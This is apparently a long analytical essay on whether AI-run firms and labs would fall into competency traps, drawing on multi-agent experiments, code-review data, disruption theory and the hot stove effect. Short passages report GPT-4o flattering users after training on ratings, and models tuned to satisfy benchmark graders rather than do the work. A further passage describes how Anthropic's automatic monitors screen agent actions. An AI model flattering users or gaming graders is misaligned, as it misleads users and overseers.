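Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to compression. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which use up the token budget. The budget of 4,800 tokens works out to about 670 tokens a turn for the single agent and about 110 for the most elaborate team. The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, or about 30 tokens a turn. That prediction extends well beyond the teams used to fit the curve, and no firm would hold ten agents to the budget of one. With more computing power, agents could write longer messages, but the experiment kept the budget fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the loss would remain.

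Passing information through a coordinator also had some benefit. Agents sometimes failed to use a fact they had already established. The rate of these errors was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, and a coordinator that combined the other agents' work reduced it to 8.3%. Patel suggests, in a footnote to his claim about miscommunication, that firms might want to keep the channel between AIs narrow, because having to compress information can turn it into insight.

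This experiment used models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each, and all the tasks were far smaller than running a firm. Extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on roughly 45% of attempts, and this result held up best in the statistical checks. If it holds generally, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people will presumably give them harder ones. An AI-run firm should therefore lose less information in reporting than a human firm, because it needs fewer layers and can keep the original records. It would still lose some wherever one agent has to summarize for another.

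### Where people are still the bottleneck

People still run most organizations that use AI, and they check the work as AI does more of it. This puts pressure on them because their attention cannot grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

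The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

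This comes close to measuring fixed attention directly. It is less clear whether fixed attention did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but their measures could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard the company as a favourable case, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

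The same company had an experience similar to method B. Its developers' output rose by only about 12% when they began using AI, but had nearly doubled after about nine months. A firm that judged the tools after a few weeks could easily have dropped them. Practice may not explain all of the gain, because better models also came out during those months and productive developers may have used AI more.

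*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, including prominent AI developers. It reports that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. He et al. likewise found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human reviewer. So reviewers don't seem to give code less attention because AI wrote it. More likely, the people who produce the most code get the least review.

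Anthropic reports the same constraint, saying that human code review now limits its pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up as 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If checking takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only five times faster.

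Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero to five devised by Epoch AI, a research organization, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none.

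There are good reasons to treat the 26% as a rough estimate. Anthropic based it on internal records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The experiments on lenient AI graders support the second concern. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

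The index also doesn't measure how closely people supervise, but other figures from the same post give some idea. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, and a separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

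People still make most of the choices that matter for a competency trap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Whether to give method B a proper trial is mainly a decision about what to do, so for now it depends on people finding time for it, and they have more output to look at than before.

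### Old beliefs in many copies

People have begun to use AI to decide what to look at. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% of developers used AI to choose which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between whole pull requests. This eases the limit on how much people can read, but it makes how the AI ranks importance matter more.

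Suppose a company sells cheap printers and makes its profit on ink. Its managers think there is only a 2% chance that customers would pay much more for a printer with cheap ink. A market test then gives a result that is three times as likely if customers would pay more than if they wouldn't. Careful managers who update correctly will raise their estimate to just under 6%, and will probably still drop the idea. They will drop it because they began with a belief that was reasonable when they formed it and one test was not enough to overturn it, not because they read too little or received a garbled report. Less careful managers would find a reason to disregard the test altogether.

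An AI could avoid the carelessness. The starting belief is harder to remove, because anyone who learns from experience has to start with some belief. Copying may make the problem worse. If a thousand copies of one model start at 2% and see the same test result, all of them end up just under 6%. A human firm might employ someone who had started at 30%, perhaps because she used to work for a rival. The same result would take her to 56%, so she would argue for the new printer.

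Patel thinks it is an advantage that an AI-run firm could express a single thesis, and it probably is when the thesis is right. He also warns, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, that a very large firm's internal planning can drift away from market realities, and he relies on profits and losses to correct the drift. The printer company might lose its customers to a competitor before that correction came.

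A firm could guard against this by using models with different training and so, perhaps, different beliefs, but there is little evidence yet that this helps. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web-browsing tasks. Those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams of peers gained about two points, mostly because of their stronger member. These tasks have known answers, so they don't test whether a mixed team would notice sooner that an old belief had become false. But an owner who chose teams by their scores on such tasks would usually pick identical copies of the best model, and no model would then dissent when the market changed.

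## Would customers hold an AI back as they hold firms back?

A firm may leave a better method undeveloped because its customers won't pay for it, even if the firm knows about the method and employs nobody with a stake in the old one. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, proposed this explanation after studying makers of disk drives, which store computers' data. Established firms led the industry in new technologies of every sort, even radical ones, as long as existing customers had a use for them. They failed with simpler technologies that were at first useful only in new markets, because they gave money and staff to projects aimed at powerful customers. The simpler technologies improved until mainstream buyers wanted them too, and by then newcomers had the experience with them that established firms lacked.

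### How Seagate missed the small drive

In the mid-1980s Seagate sold 5.25-inch drives to makers of desktop computers. Rodime, a Scottish newcomer, developed a 3.5-inch drive in 1984, and Seagate's engineers had working prototypes by early 1985. Christensen (1997) recounts in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that Seagate's marketing staff showed the prototypes to existing customers, such as IBM. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the small drive held only 20 and cost more per megabyte. It was also lighter and tougher, but that mattered little in a desktop computer. The program manager lowered his sales forecast, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project because the same engineering effort would earn more from 5.25-inch drives.

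Conner Peripherals, which was spun off from Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mainly for portable computers. Nearly all of its first-year revenue of $113 million came from Compaq, which had also invested $30 million in startup funding. By the time Seagate began shipping its own 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

Growth rates explain why Seagate's customers changed their minds. Desktop buyers wanted about 25% more capacity each year, while the capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year. If the small drive improved as fast as the larger one had, a drive with half the capacity that buyers wanted would catch up in under four years, since (1.5/1.25)ᵗ = 2 when t is about 3.8. Christensen dates the actual crossing to 1988, three years after Seagate's prototypes.

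The pattern across these cases fits what customers wanted better than it fits the difficulty of the engineering. In the next transition, a newcomer, Prairietek, announced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and captured nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner, an established firm, announced its own early the next year and had 95% of the market by December. Its customers already made laptops, so they wanted a lighter drive. Established firms had also each spent more than $100 million on a better recording head that their customers wanted, so they weren't timid.

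### Would it happen without people?

Suppose software replaced everyone at Seagate while IBM and the other buyers stayed the same. The software would have the same forecasts, which projected more revenue from the 5.25-inch drive. It might be better than Seagate's managers at imagining a market for portable computers, but it would still need money to develop a product for customers it didn't yet have.

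The two-method example shows how this could hold back even a learner that had no human failings and knew everything. Method A yields 6 a round, and method B yields 3 at first and 0.35 more with each use. Suppose the learner sells its results and must earn 5 a round to pay its bills. B would fall short of the bills by a total of 6.75 over its first six uses and cover them from the seventh. A learner with no savings can't get through those six rounds, even if it knows exactly how B will improve and cares only about the long run. It could first use A for seven rounds and save 1 each time, or it could borrow 6.75.

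Christensen and Bower similarly argue that the interests of the outside parties who provide a firm's resources strongly limit how far it can change its strategy. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) quote this claim in *Disruptive Innovation*, a review of the research, and add a process inside the firm that depends more on people. Middle managers filter ideas before senior managers see them, and they favour projects with large markets and identifiable customers. Career concerns could explain some of this, so part of the mechanism might disappear if AI replaced the managers.

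The review also describes a remedy, a separate unit that can adopt its own processes and pursue its own opportunities. One newspaper in a study of the move to digital media set up such a unit from the outset and kept its lead. If a new unit with new customers succeeds where the parent firm fails, the parent's obligations are probably a large part of the problem. But how executives see a new technology matters too. They gave it more money when they saw it as a threat than as an opportunity, though other kinds of inertia could still stop the firm from adopting it.

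### How often does this happen?

Disk drives are an unusual industry, which Christensen chose because it changes so fast. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested his theory more widely in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples and asked experts on each case whether four elements of the theory were present. They did not mention the theory until the end of each interview, to avoid biasing the answers.

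| Element | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products were outgrowing what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Many of the cases had other explanations. Local butchers lost out to big meatpackers partly because railways made it possible to ship meat long distances, and the experts doubted that the butchers had been improving beforehand. In at least 30% of the cases, newcomers did well partly because so many entered that some were bound to find a good business model. Christensen and Bower had also warned that companies ignoring the 1.8-inch drive would lose to newcomers. A Conner executive publicly disagreed, and they rejected the objection. The executive was right, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch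 drives.

The economist Joshua Gans argued in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) that the count of seven was too strict. He thought the theory was only about well-run firms, so the 24 cases without steady improvement should not count against it. He also thought that outgrowing customers' needs was a side issue, since a firm could serve its customers perfectly and still get into trouble. He would have counted how many of the other 53 cases involved an established firm suffering a blow it did not recover from.

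The table's totals don't settle the matter, because anywhere from 24 to 48 of those 53 firms could have met even the looser standard of floundering. A co-author of the study replied in the comments that outgrowing customers' needs creates the opening for newcomers, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases themselves, which should have favoured the theory. *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), which the journal published in reply, includes a complaint that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries.

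None of the four elements directly measures whether customers' wishes decided where firms invested. The closest is that established firms could have responded but didn't, which was true in 47 cases. One disk-drive expert told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate matched the theory with the 3.5-inch drive, but that it lost its lead only temporarily and that drive makers usually responded well to such threats. King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as a warning rather than a prediction.

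Some evidence suggests that the theory of disruption can predict which ventures survive. Christensen and colleagues report a study of 48 new ventures at Intel, in which researchers used the theory to predict survival without knowing the outcomes. They expected a venture to succeed if it improved a product in a market where Intel was already established, or if it was disruptive and had its own unit. These predictions did better than chance, but only about 10% of the ventures survived, so the result depends on roughly five successes. Customers can clearly hold a firm back, but how often they do is uncertain, and we should not assume that an AI company would suffer worse than Intel did.

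### Sharing computing power with users

AI companies depend very directly on outside money because they use the same kind of chips to serve users and to do research. A chip can't do both at once. When image generation in ChatGPT suddenly became popular in spring 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to borrow computing power from research to keep up.

The overall figures don't suggest that serving users left OpenAI short of computing power for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on serving users. OpenAI's revenue that year was reportedly below $4 billion, so customers' payments would not have covered even the research share, and investors paid for much of it.

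A large research budget doesn't protect a firm from a competency trap if it all goes to improving the current product. Seagate had enough engineers to develop its small drive, but cancelled it because it wanted them to work on larger ones. An AI laboratory could spend billions on the next version of its current design and nothing on a different one that would at first give users worse answers. Estimates of total spending can't show whether this is happening. Better evidence would be the share of computing power that goes to designs no customer would yet pay for, but laboratories do not normally publish this.

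### Users who want the old model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its earlier flagship, from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmer manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also adjusted GPT-5 to sound friendlier. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

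As at Seagate, paying customers preferred a familiar product and the company gave way. Unlike Seagate's customers, though, OpenAI's did not hold back new products. Their objections kept an old model in service for about six months, but GPT-5 was already finished, and OpenAI continued to develop and release newer models during that time. Responding to the objections took some computing power and staff time, and OpenAI changed GPT-5's manner.

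GPT-4o's users may have been right to object. If they valued warmth and GPT-5 had less of it, GPT-5 was a worse product for them, much as a 3.5-inch drive was a worse product for a desktop in 1985. The case would match the disk drives more closely if users had objected to a prototype and OpenAI had dropped the whole design. A company would have little reason to publicize such a decision, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

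### Training on what users like

User ratings can also change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. Trials with users had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

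When IBM turned down Seagate's finished prototype, Seagate's engineers still knew how to build small drives and could return to them three years later. A model trained on ratings, however, becomes less likely to produce the kind of answer that users rate poorly. If users would have come to prefer that kind of answer after a month, the company might never find out. Flattery was relatively easy to notice because people complained about it publicly, but users don't complain about the absence of an answer they have never seen.

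A popular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can have a similar effect, since it rewards whatever its designers thought worth testing when they wrote it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives the example of SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. A developer training mainly to raise a benchmark score could produce a model that was better at satisfying graders but little better at the work. However, the developer chooses the test and can change it much more easily than Seagate could change what IBM wanted.

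### Money from investors, and a laboratory that serves itself

The learner that fell 6.75 short could escape if an investor covered the gap. Conner got similar help from its investor Compaq, but Compaq was also the customer, so its money came with a request for the new product. Investors with no particular product in mind might leave a laboratory freer to try a design that would not make money for years.

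Investors are still outside parties with interests of their own. According to resource-dependence theory, on which Christensen and Bower built, whoever supplies what an organization needs to survive ultimately determines what it can do. In this theory, the suppliers include capital markets and donors as well as customers. If investors decide each year whether to continue funding a laboratory based on its revenue, customers' preferences still indirectly influence its work. If they look at benchmark scores instead, the preferences of whoever wrote the benchmark influence it. The laboratory is free to develop method B only as long as investors are willing to wait, and they usually know less than the laboratory does about how good the method could become.

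A laboratory could also become the main user of its own research AI. Reed observes that the industry has converged on coding and AI research, and quotes Altman's remark that perhaps nothing matters as much as being able to use AI to do AI research faster. Anthropic already relies heavily on its own models for research and development. If a model's purpose is to help build its successor, the opinions of people who want a friendly chatbot matter much less.

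The history of disk drives gives only limited reason to think that in-house customers would hold a producer back less. IBM made drives for its own computers, and according to Christensen, its disk-drive operation was the only one of the 17 in the industry in 1976 that had not failed or been acquired by 1995. But Control Data also made drives for its own computers, and its operation was among the 16 that failed or were acquired. A department that uses a product can be as attached to its present needs as an outside buyer. A laboratory's researchers are now the customers whose opinion counts, and if they have built their tools around the current model, an assistant with a new design will probably seem worse to them during its first weeks.

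A laboratory also can't buy chips with research, so unless it already owns enough, someone has to keep paying for them. The larger the research program, the more it depends on that funding. Enough computing power and savings to last through the period when the new method does worse would do the most to reduce this dependence. Whether the laboratory has them depends on how much its owners can afford and has little to do with how intelligent the AI is.

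### Would an AI improve without users?

Reed argues that cutting an AI off from users would harm it. He doubts that automating AI research inside a data center would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in most fields, because getting good at most things requires practice on real problems.

Reed's argument depends on a difference between coding and most other work. A program is text, so a model that reads code is reading the work itself, whereas the text available for most jobs is commentary and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of on games. He argues that learning more efficiently from data would not help when the relevant data doesn't exist.

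He considers whether an AI could simulate the practice instead, and gives two objections. Without access to the real task, an AI would have difficulty telling whether it was improving, and would end up getting better at its own tests. More fundamentally, some of the information does not exist until people act. Customers reveal their preferences about a new product only by choosing, a point close to Hayek's objection to central control. He makes the same reply to the idea that isolated AI researchers could invent a perfect method of learning on the job and use it as soon as they got out, because they would need varied real problems to find out which method was best.

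Reed admits that parts of his argument are guesswork and warns that his claims are bombastic. The argument is also weaker for AI research than for running a company or treating patients, because a laboratory that uses AI to write its training software has a supply of real problems and can run experiments to see whether the results are good. Reed argues against a rapid spread from AI research to everything else, so someone who expects an explosion only in AI research could accept most of what he says.

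Seagate asked its customers about the prototype, and they told it accurately what they wanted. Its difficulty came from a lack of contact with people who made portable computers, a market that barely existed. The largest early market for the 1.8-inch drive was portable heart monitors, which a survey of computer makers probably would not have uncovered.

An AI with hundreds of millions of users would encounter many more unusual needs than Seagate did. Whether it learned from them would depend on how its developer combined users' feedback. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 users rate method A at 6 and method B at 3, while the other ten rate A at 2 and B at 10. The average is 5.96 for A and 3.07 for B, so a developer that trains on the average will drop B. A newcomer that served only those ten users would keep B.

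## Would a learner without human failings still favour what it already does well?

A learner with no career to protect, unlimited attention and plenty of savings could still abandon the better of two methods because its first result with that method was bad. Once it stops trying the method, it never gets the further results that would correct its low opinion. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on one stove, avoids all stoves afterwards and so never finds out that most of them are cold.

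Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that a learner that simply repeats whatever has succeeded will act as if it dislikes risk and resists change. It develops an exploitation bias, meaning that it tries options that are uncertain, or whose benefits come slowly, less than their true value warrants. Firms and people often seem to behave this way, and the paper offers an alternative to the usual explanation that their temperament or culture is responsible.

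### How one bad result can settle the matter

Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0, while an unfamiliar one gives rewards that are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The learner tries the unfamiliar option once and drops it permanently if the reward is below 0. This happens 31% of the time, because 0 is only half a standard deviation below the mean. The learner then never discovers its error, because it gets no more evidence about the option it dropped.

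Requiring more trials before deciding makes this mistake rarer, but the learner doesn't know in advance whether the unfamiliar option is better or worse than the familiar one. If it is worse, each extra trial will, on average, give a worse result than the familiar option would have.

| Trials before deciding | Chance of dropping an option that pays 1 more than the familiar one | Average cost of the trials if the option pays 1 less |
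|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1 |
| 4 | 16% | 4 |
| 9 | 7% | 9 |
| 16 | 2% | 16 |

If nine of ten unfamiliar options return 1 less per trial than the familiar one and the tenth returns 1 more, trying each of the ten sixteen times loses 144 on the nine worse options and gains 16 on the better one. The learner then needs another 128 rounds with the better option to break even.

Luck can also make a worse option look better. An option that averages 1 less than the familiar one will give a positive first result 31% of the time. But the learner will then use it again and learn from further results how bad it is. The two errors are equally common at first, but the learner corrects only this one.

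A learner that keeps checking still has this problem. Suppose it uses the unfamiliar option until the average of all its results falls below 0, then drops it for good. It will eventually drop every option that returns 1 less on average, but it will also drop 47% of the options that return 1 more, because a few bad early results can pull the average below 0.

The chance that a single trial makes the learner drop the better option depends heavily on the amount of noise. It would be only 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, and 42% with a standard deviation of 5. This is why a learner with no dislike of risk can look risk-averse. New methods are at a similar disadvantage, because they usually work worse before the learner has practised them.

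Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise, or when the learner remembers its results less reliably. A forgetful learner will sometimes go back to an option that once gave poor results, but forgetting also makes it more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

### Learners with perfect statistics

The learner in these examples follows crude rules. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that part of the problem would remain for a more capable learner. He considers learners that never drop an option completely but use it less after a bad start, such as a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university whose earlier graduates disappointed it.

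In his main example, put in terms of hiring, a firm takes on two graduates from a university. If they do better than expected, it hires ten more, and otherwise it hires one more. The firm then judges the university by the plain average of everyone it has hired from there. If the university's graduates are exactly as good as expected on average, and their performance has a standard deviation of 1, the firm's estimate will be 0.141 too low on average, and about 59% of such firms will underestimate the university.

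The averaging is fair, so the error must come from the number of people hired. If the first two graduates average 1 above expectation, the next ten dilute their good luck, and the final average is expected to be only 0.17 too high. If the first two average 1 below, only one more is hired to dilute their bad luck, and the final average is expected to be 0.67 too low. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final average is expected to be too low overall.

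The size of the error in this two-stage case is

σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of early trials, and h and l are the numbers of later trials after a good and a bad start. The error disappears if h equals l, that is, if the learner decides at the outset how many trials to run and ignores the early results. It also shrinks as the trials add up. Denrell proves that the direction of the bias is the same for any distribution of results, as long as better early results lead to more later trials.

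A firm could correct for this by taking account of how few graduates it had seen. The ideal method is Bayesian updating, in which a learner starts from a reasonable belief about how universities vary and adjusts it according to the strength of the evidence. Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are unbiased when averaged over universities of all qualities. Even so, most of the learners end up believing that their university is below average, although they all know that only half of universities are. In his simulations, 57.7% did so when the noise in a single result had five times the variance of the real differences between universities, and 53.4% did so when the two variances were equal.

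These two findings are compatible because the low opinions are milder than the high ones. Learners with low opinions have seen few graduates, so they stay close to their starting belief, while learners with high opinions have seen many, and some of them are very enthusiastic. Each learner's belief is right for the evidence it has. An observer who counted opinions would still find that most learners were pessimistic, and might look for a prejudice that doesn't exist.

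This effect is mild compared with the 31% example. A software system that applied good statistics would therefore avoid much of the hot stove effect. But the statistics would not supply the missing results, and a learner that believes an option is slightly worse than its current one will normally keep using the current one.

### Methods that improve late

So far, each option's average reward has stayed constant across trials. In a competency trap, the better method improves with practice, which makes the problem worse. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) asked whether the trap depends on short-sightedness, as accounts of myopic learning suggest.

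They assumed a rational learner that looks ahead and follows the optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. It chooses between options with the same expected value, some of which give high rewards at first and decline with practice, while others give low rewards at first and improve. They found that even this learner comes to prefer the options with high early rewards. They attribute this to the uneven correction of errors described above, and conclude that many selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers.

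A small example shows how sound decisions can lead to such a preference. A learner has twenty rounds and a familiar method that pays 6 a round. It may come across either of two unfamiliar methods, each of which would pay 165 in total if the learner used it in all twenty rounds:

- the early payer yields 10 for the first fifteen uses and 3 after that
- the late improver yields 3 for the first five uses and 10 after that

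The learner also knows that only one in five methods that start at 3 ever improve, and that the improvement comes on the sixth use.

If the learner tries the method with high early yields, it gets 10 on the first use and keeps using it. On the sixteenth use the yield drops to 3, and the learner goes back to the familiar method, finishing with 177. Continued use corrected its overly favourable first impression.

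If the learner meets the late improver, it gets 3 on the first try and has to decide whether to continue with nineteen rounds left. Continuing would gain 48 if the method improved and lose 15 if it didn't. With a one in five chance of improvement, the learner would lose 2.4 on average, so it stops and finishes with 117. It never finds out that its first impression was too unfavourable. A learner looking back on both experiences would remember the early payer as a great success and the late improver as a failure.

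### Is this a mistake or a price worth paying?

Dropping the late improver was the right decision given what the learner knew. The learner lost 48 in one case out of five and saved 15 in each of the other four. Someone who studied only the famous methods that firms rejected, and not the many duds they also rejected, would think the decision was a mistake.

The bias becomes a mistake when the learner has the wrong numbers, such as a wrong estimate of the time it has left. In the example, persisting becomes worthwhile with more than 22 rounds remaining, and with 100 remaining it would gain 62.4 on average. A laboratory that expects to use a design for years but judges it by the coming quarter acts as if it had 19 rounds left when it has hundreds.

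The other number is the share of poor starters that improve, and a learner can easily misjudge it from its own records. Suppose it has tried forty methods that started at 3 and dropped each after one use. Its records contain no case of such a method improving, but it never continued with one long enough to find out. If it concludes that they never improve, it will refuse to persist however many rounds it has left. With 100 rounds remaining, a 4% chance of improvement would justify continuing, and forty abandoned trials provide no evidence about whether the true share is 4% or 0%.

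A careful learner would mark those forty cases as unknown instead of counting them as failures. This is much easier for software than for a firm, where whoever ran the trial has probably left and the file records only that the method didn't work. Whether AI systems keep their records this way depends on their design. Intelligence alone isn't enough, because even a very capable system can't recover what a note like "tried, didn't work" leaves out.

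### The larger system and the missing failures

A choice that makes sense for one learner can be bad for the group. Levinthal and March point out that useful discoveries tend to spread to other firms, while the firm that explored pays for the exploration and takes the risk. The best strategy for any single firm is often to wait and copy, but if every firm does this, there is nothing new to copy.

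Suppose ten firms are each in the position of the learner that has just got 3 from a method with a one in five chance of improving. Each would lose 2.4 on average by persisting, so none does. But if one firm persisted and published the result, the other nine could adopt the method after the sixth round if it improved. Each of them would gain 5.6 on average, or about 50 in total. The industry as a whole would therefore gain from the test, even though each firm is right to refuse to run it. Replacing every employee with software would not solve this problem, because it depends on the firms having separate owners.

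Short-term success can also hide the need for change. Levinthal and March observe that learning at one level of an organization substitutes for learning at another. Their example is a defence manufacturer that finds customers abroad when the American military budget shrinks, which relieves the pressure to reconsider its business. An AI agent that works around its tools' weaknesses by writing itself better instructions would likewise have less reason to replace the tools.

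Levinthal and March's point about failures is partly about people. Firms promote managers who have succeeded, some of them by luck, and those managers then overrate their control over events. But part of the argument would hold for any learner, because rare events seldom turn up in anyone's experience. They expect engineers in nuclear safety to become overconfident, since they almost never see a disaster, and scientists to become underconfident, since they almost never make a major discovery. If a line of research has a 1% chance per attempt of a major success, about 60% of learners will have had no major success after fifty attempts.

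Practice also makes results more predictable, which is usually welcome but can be a disadvantage when only first place counts. Suppose a hundred competitors each perform once. Ninety-nine have average ability and a standard deviation of 1. The last has practised until its average is 0.5 higher and its standard deviation is 0.5. It will beat most of its rivals most of the time, but its chance of coming first is about one in 1,700, compared with roughly one in a hundred for each of the others. Beating so many rivals takes an unusually good result, which it now rarely produces.

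Levinthal and March also describe the opposite of a competency trap, in which an organization switches too often. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones work poorly before anyone has practised them. An organization that expects too much may therefore drop each new idea for another and never become good at anything. Levinthal and March suggest that raising targets quickly, or even believing false reports about the value of exploration, can break a competency trap. The same measures could push an organization into endless switching. An AI system would face that trade-off too, since whoever sets its targets must decide how far its results can fall short before it tries something else.

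### An AI system that gave up too early

In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) documented the hot stove effect in a system where one AI model improves the code around another. The inner model answers questions about videos, and its weights stay fixed. The code around it, called a harness, decides which video frames the model sees, which tools it uses and how its output becomes an answer. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrites the harness. In the main experiments, each version answers 450 questions, and the system compares later versions with the best scorer so far, called the champion. Another 2,250 questions, which Claude never sees, show how good a version really is.

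In two runs with the same settings, Claude tried showing the inner model more frames. In one run, the new version got ten more questions right than the champion, and Claude kept raising the number of frames. In the other, the new version got ten fewer right, Claude noted in its memory that the frame count was "MINED OUT", and no later champion used more than 16 frames.

Six of the twelve runs never went beyond about 16 frames. Their final harnesses answered 64.9% of the hidden questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for the runs that used more. The frame count probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the runs that used more frames may have differed in other ways. Lin and colleagues estimate elsewhere that doubling the number of frames adds about 0.65 points, so going from 16 to 38, as one successful harness did, should add only about 0.8.

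The early scores were very unreliable. In the first ten rounds of rewriting, only 8% of the variation in how versions compared with the champion reflected real differences in quality. The comparisons were also biased in the champion's favour. It had won its position partly by luck, so its score was about one point too high, and every newcomer had to beat that inflated score. The same error would make the earlier 31% example worse. If the learner believed the familiar option yielded 1 when it actually yielded 0, the better option would have to yield more than 1 to survive its first trial, and it would fail half the time.

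Lin and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a new version is really better than the champion, given its score. The middle column below shows the results using their estimates for the first ten rounds, assuming new versions are on average as good as the champion. The last column shows what share of all winners, and of all other versions, Claude later built on.

| Result on the 450 questions | Chance that the new version is really better | Share that Claude built on |
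|---|---|---|
| Ten more right than the champion | 73% | 77% |
| Same score as the champion | 58% | 8% |
| Ten fewer right than the champion | 41% | 8% |

A version that only ties with the champion is more likely than not to be an improvement, but the system treated it like one that clearly lost. Among abandoned versions that the researchers also tested on the hidden questions, 37% beat the champion. The share among all abandoned versions may be lower, because in most runs the researchers tested only the more promising ones.

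By the standard of the earlier example, this was a mistake rather than a reasonable trade-off. Most runs had room for 150 versions, so retesting the idea of using more frames would have used less than 1% of the budget, and the idea still had perhaps a 40% chance of being an improvement. Claude seldom returned to a direction it had rejected.

The study can't show how much of this came from the system's design and how much from Claude, because all the runs used the same model to write the code. The system had no promotion prospects or customers, which rules out several of the human causes. But the model was trained on human writing, including many reports that treat one failed trial as final, and it may have learned to do the same.

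### Why searching more widely did not help

Making the system explore more widely didn't help when Lin and colleagues tried it, because the system still judged each version by a single noisy score against a champion whose own score was inflated by luck. They changed which earlier version Claude started from when it wrote a new one. The share of new versions based on the champion fell from 47% to 30% under one rule and to 8% when the choice was random, but the final harnesses differed by at most half a point.

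Claude did no better when it could change more parts of the harness. With the same budget of 87 versions, runs that could change only how the harness retrieved parts of a video improved their scores by 6.4 points, while runs that could change everything improved by 5.1. The wider search tried more combinations but tested each one about 1.7 times on average instead of 3.5. Lin and colleagues calculate that the wider search had a 14% chance of recognizing a real one-point improvement, compared with 45% for the narrower one. A learner that explores more on a fixed budget learns less about each thing it tries, and may keep using what it has because nothing else has clearly beaten it.

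More questions would reduce the noise only slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. An early comparison with 450 questions had an error of about 1.5 points. Using all 2,700 in the experiment would still leave an error of about 0.6 points, roughly the size of the gain from doubling the frames, and would leave no hidden questions for checking the results.

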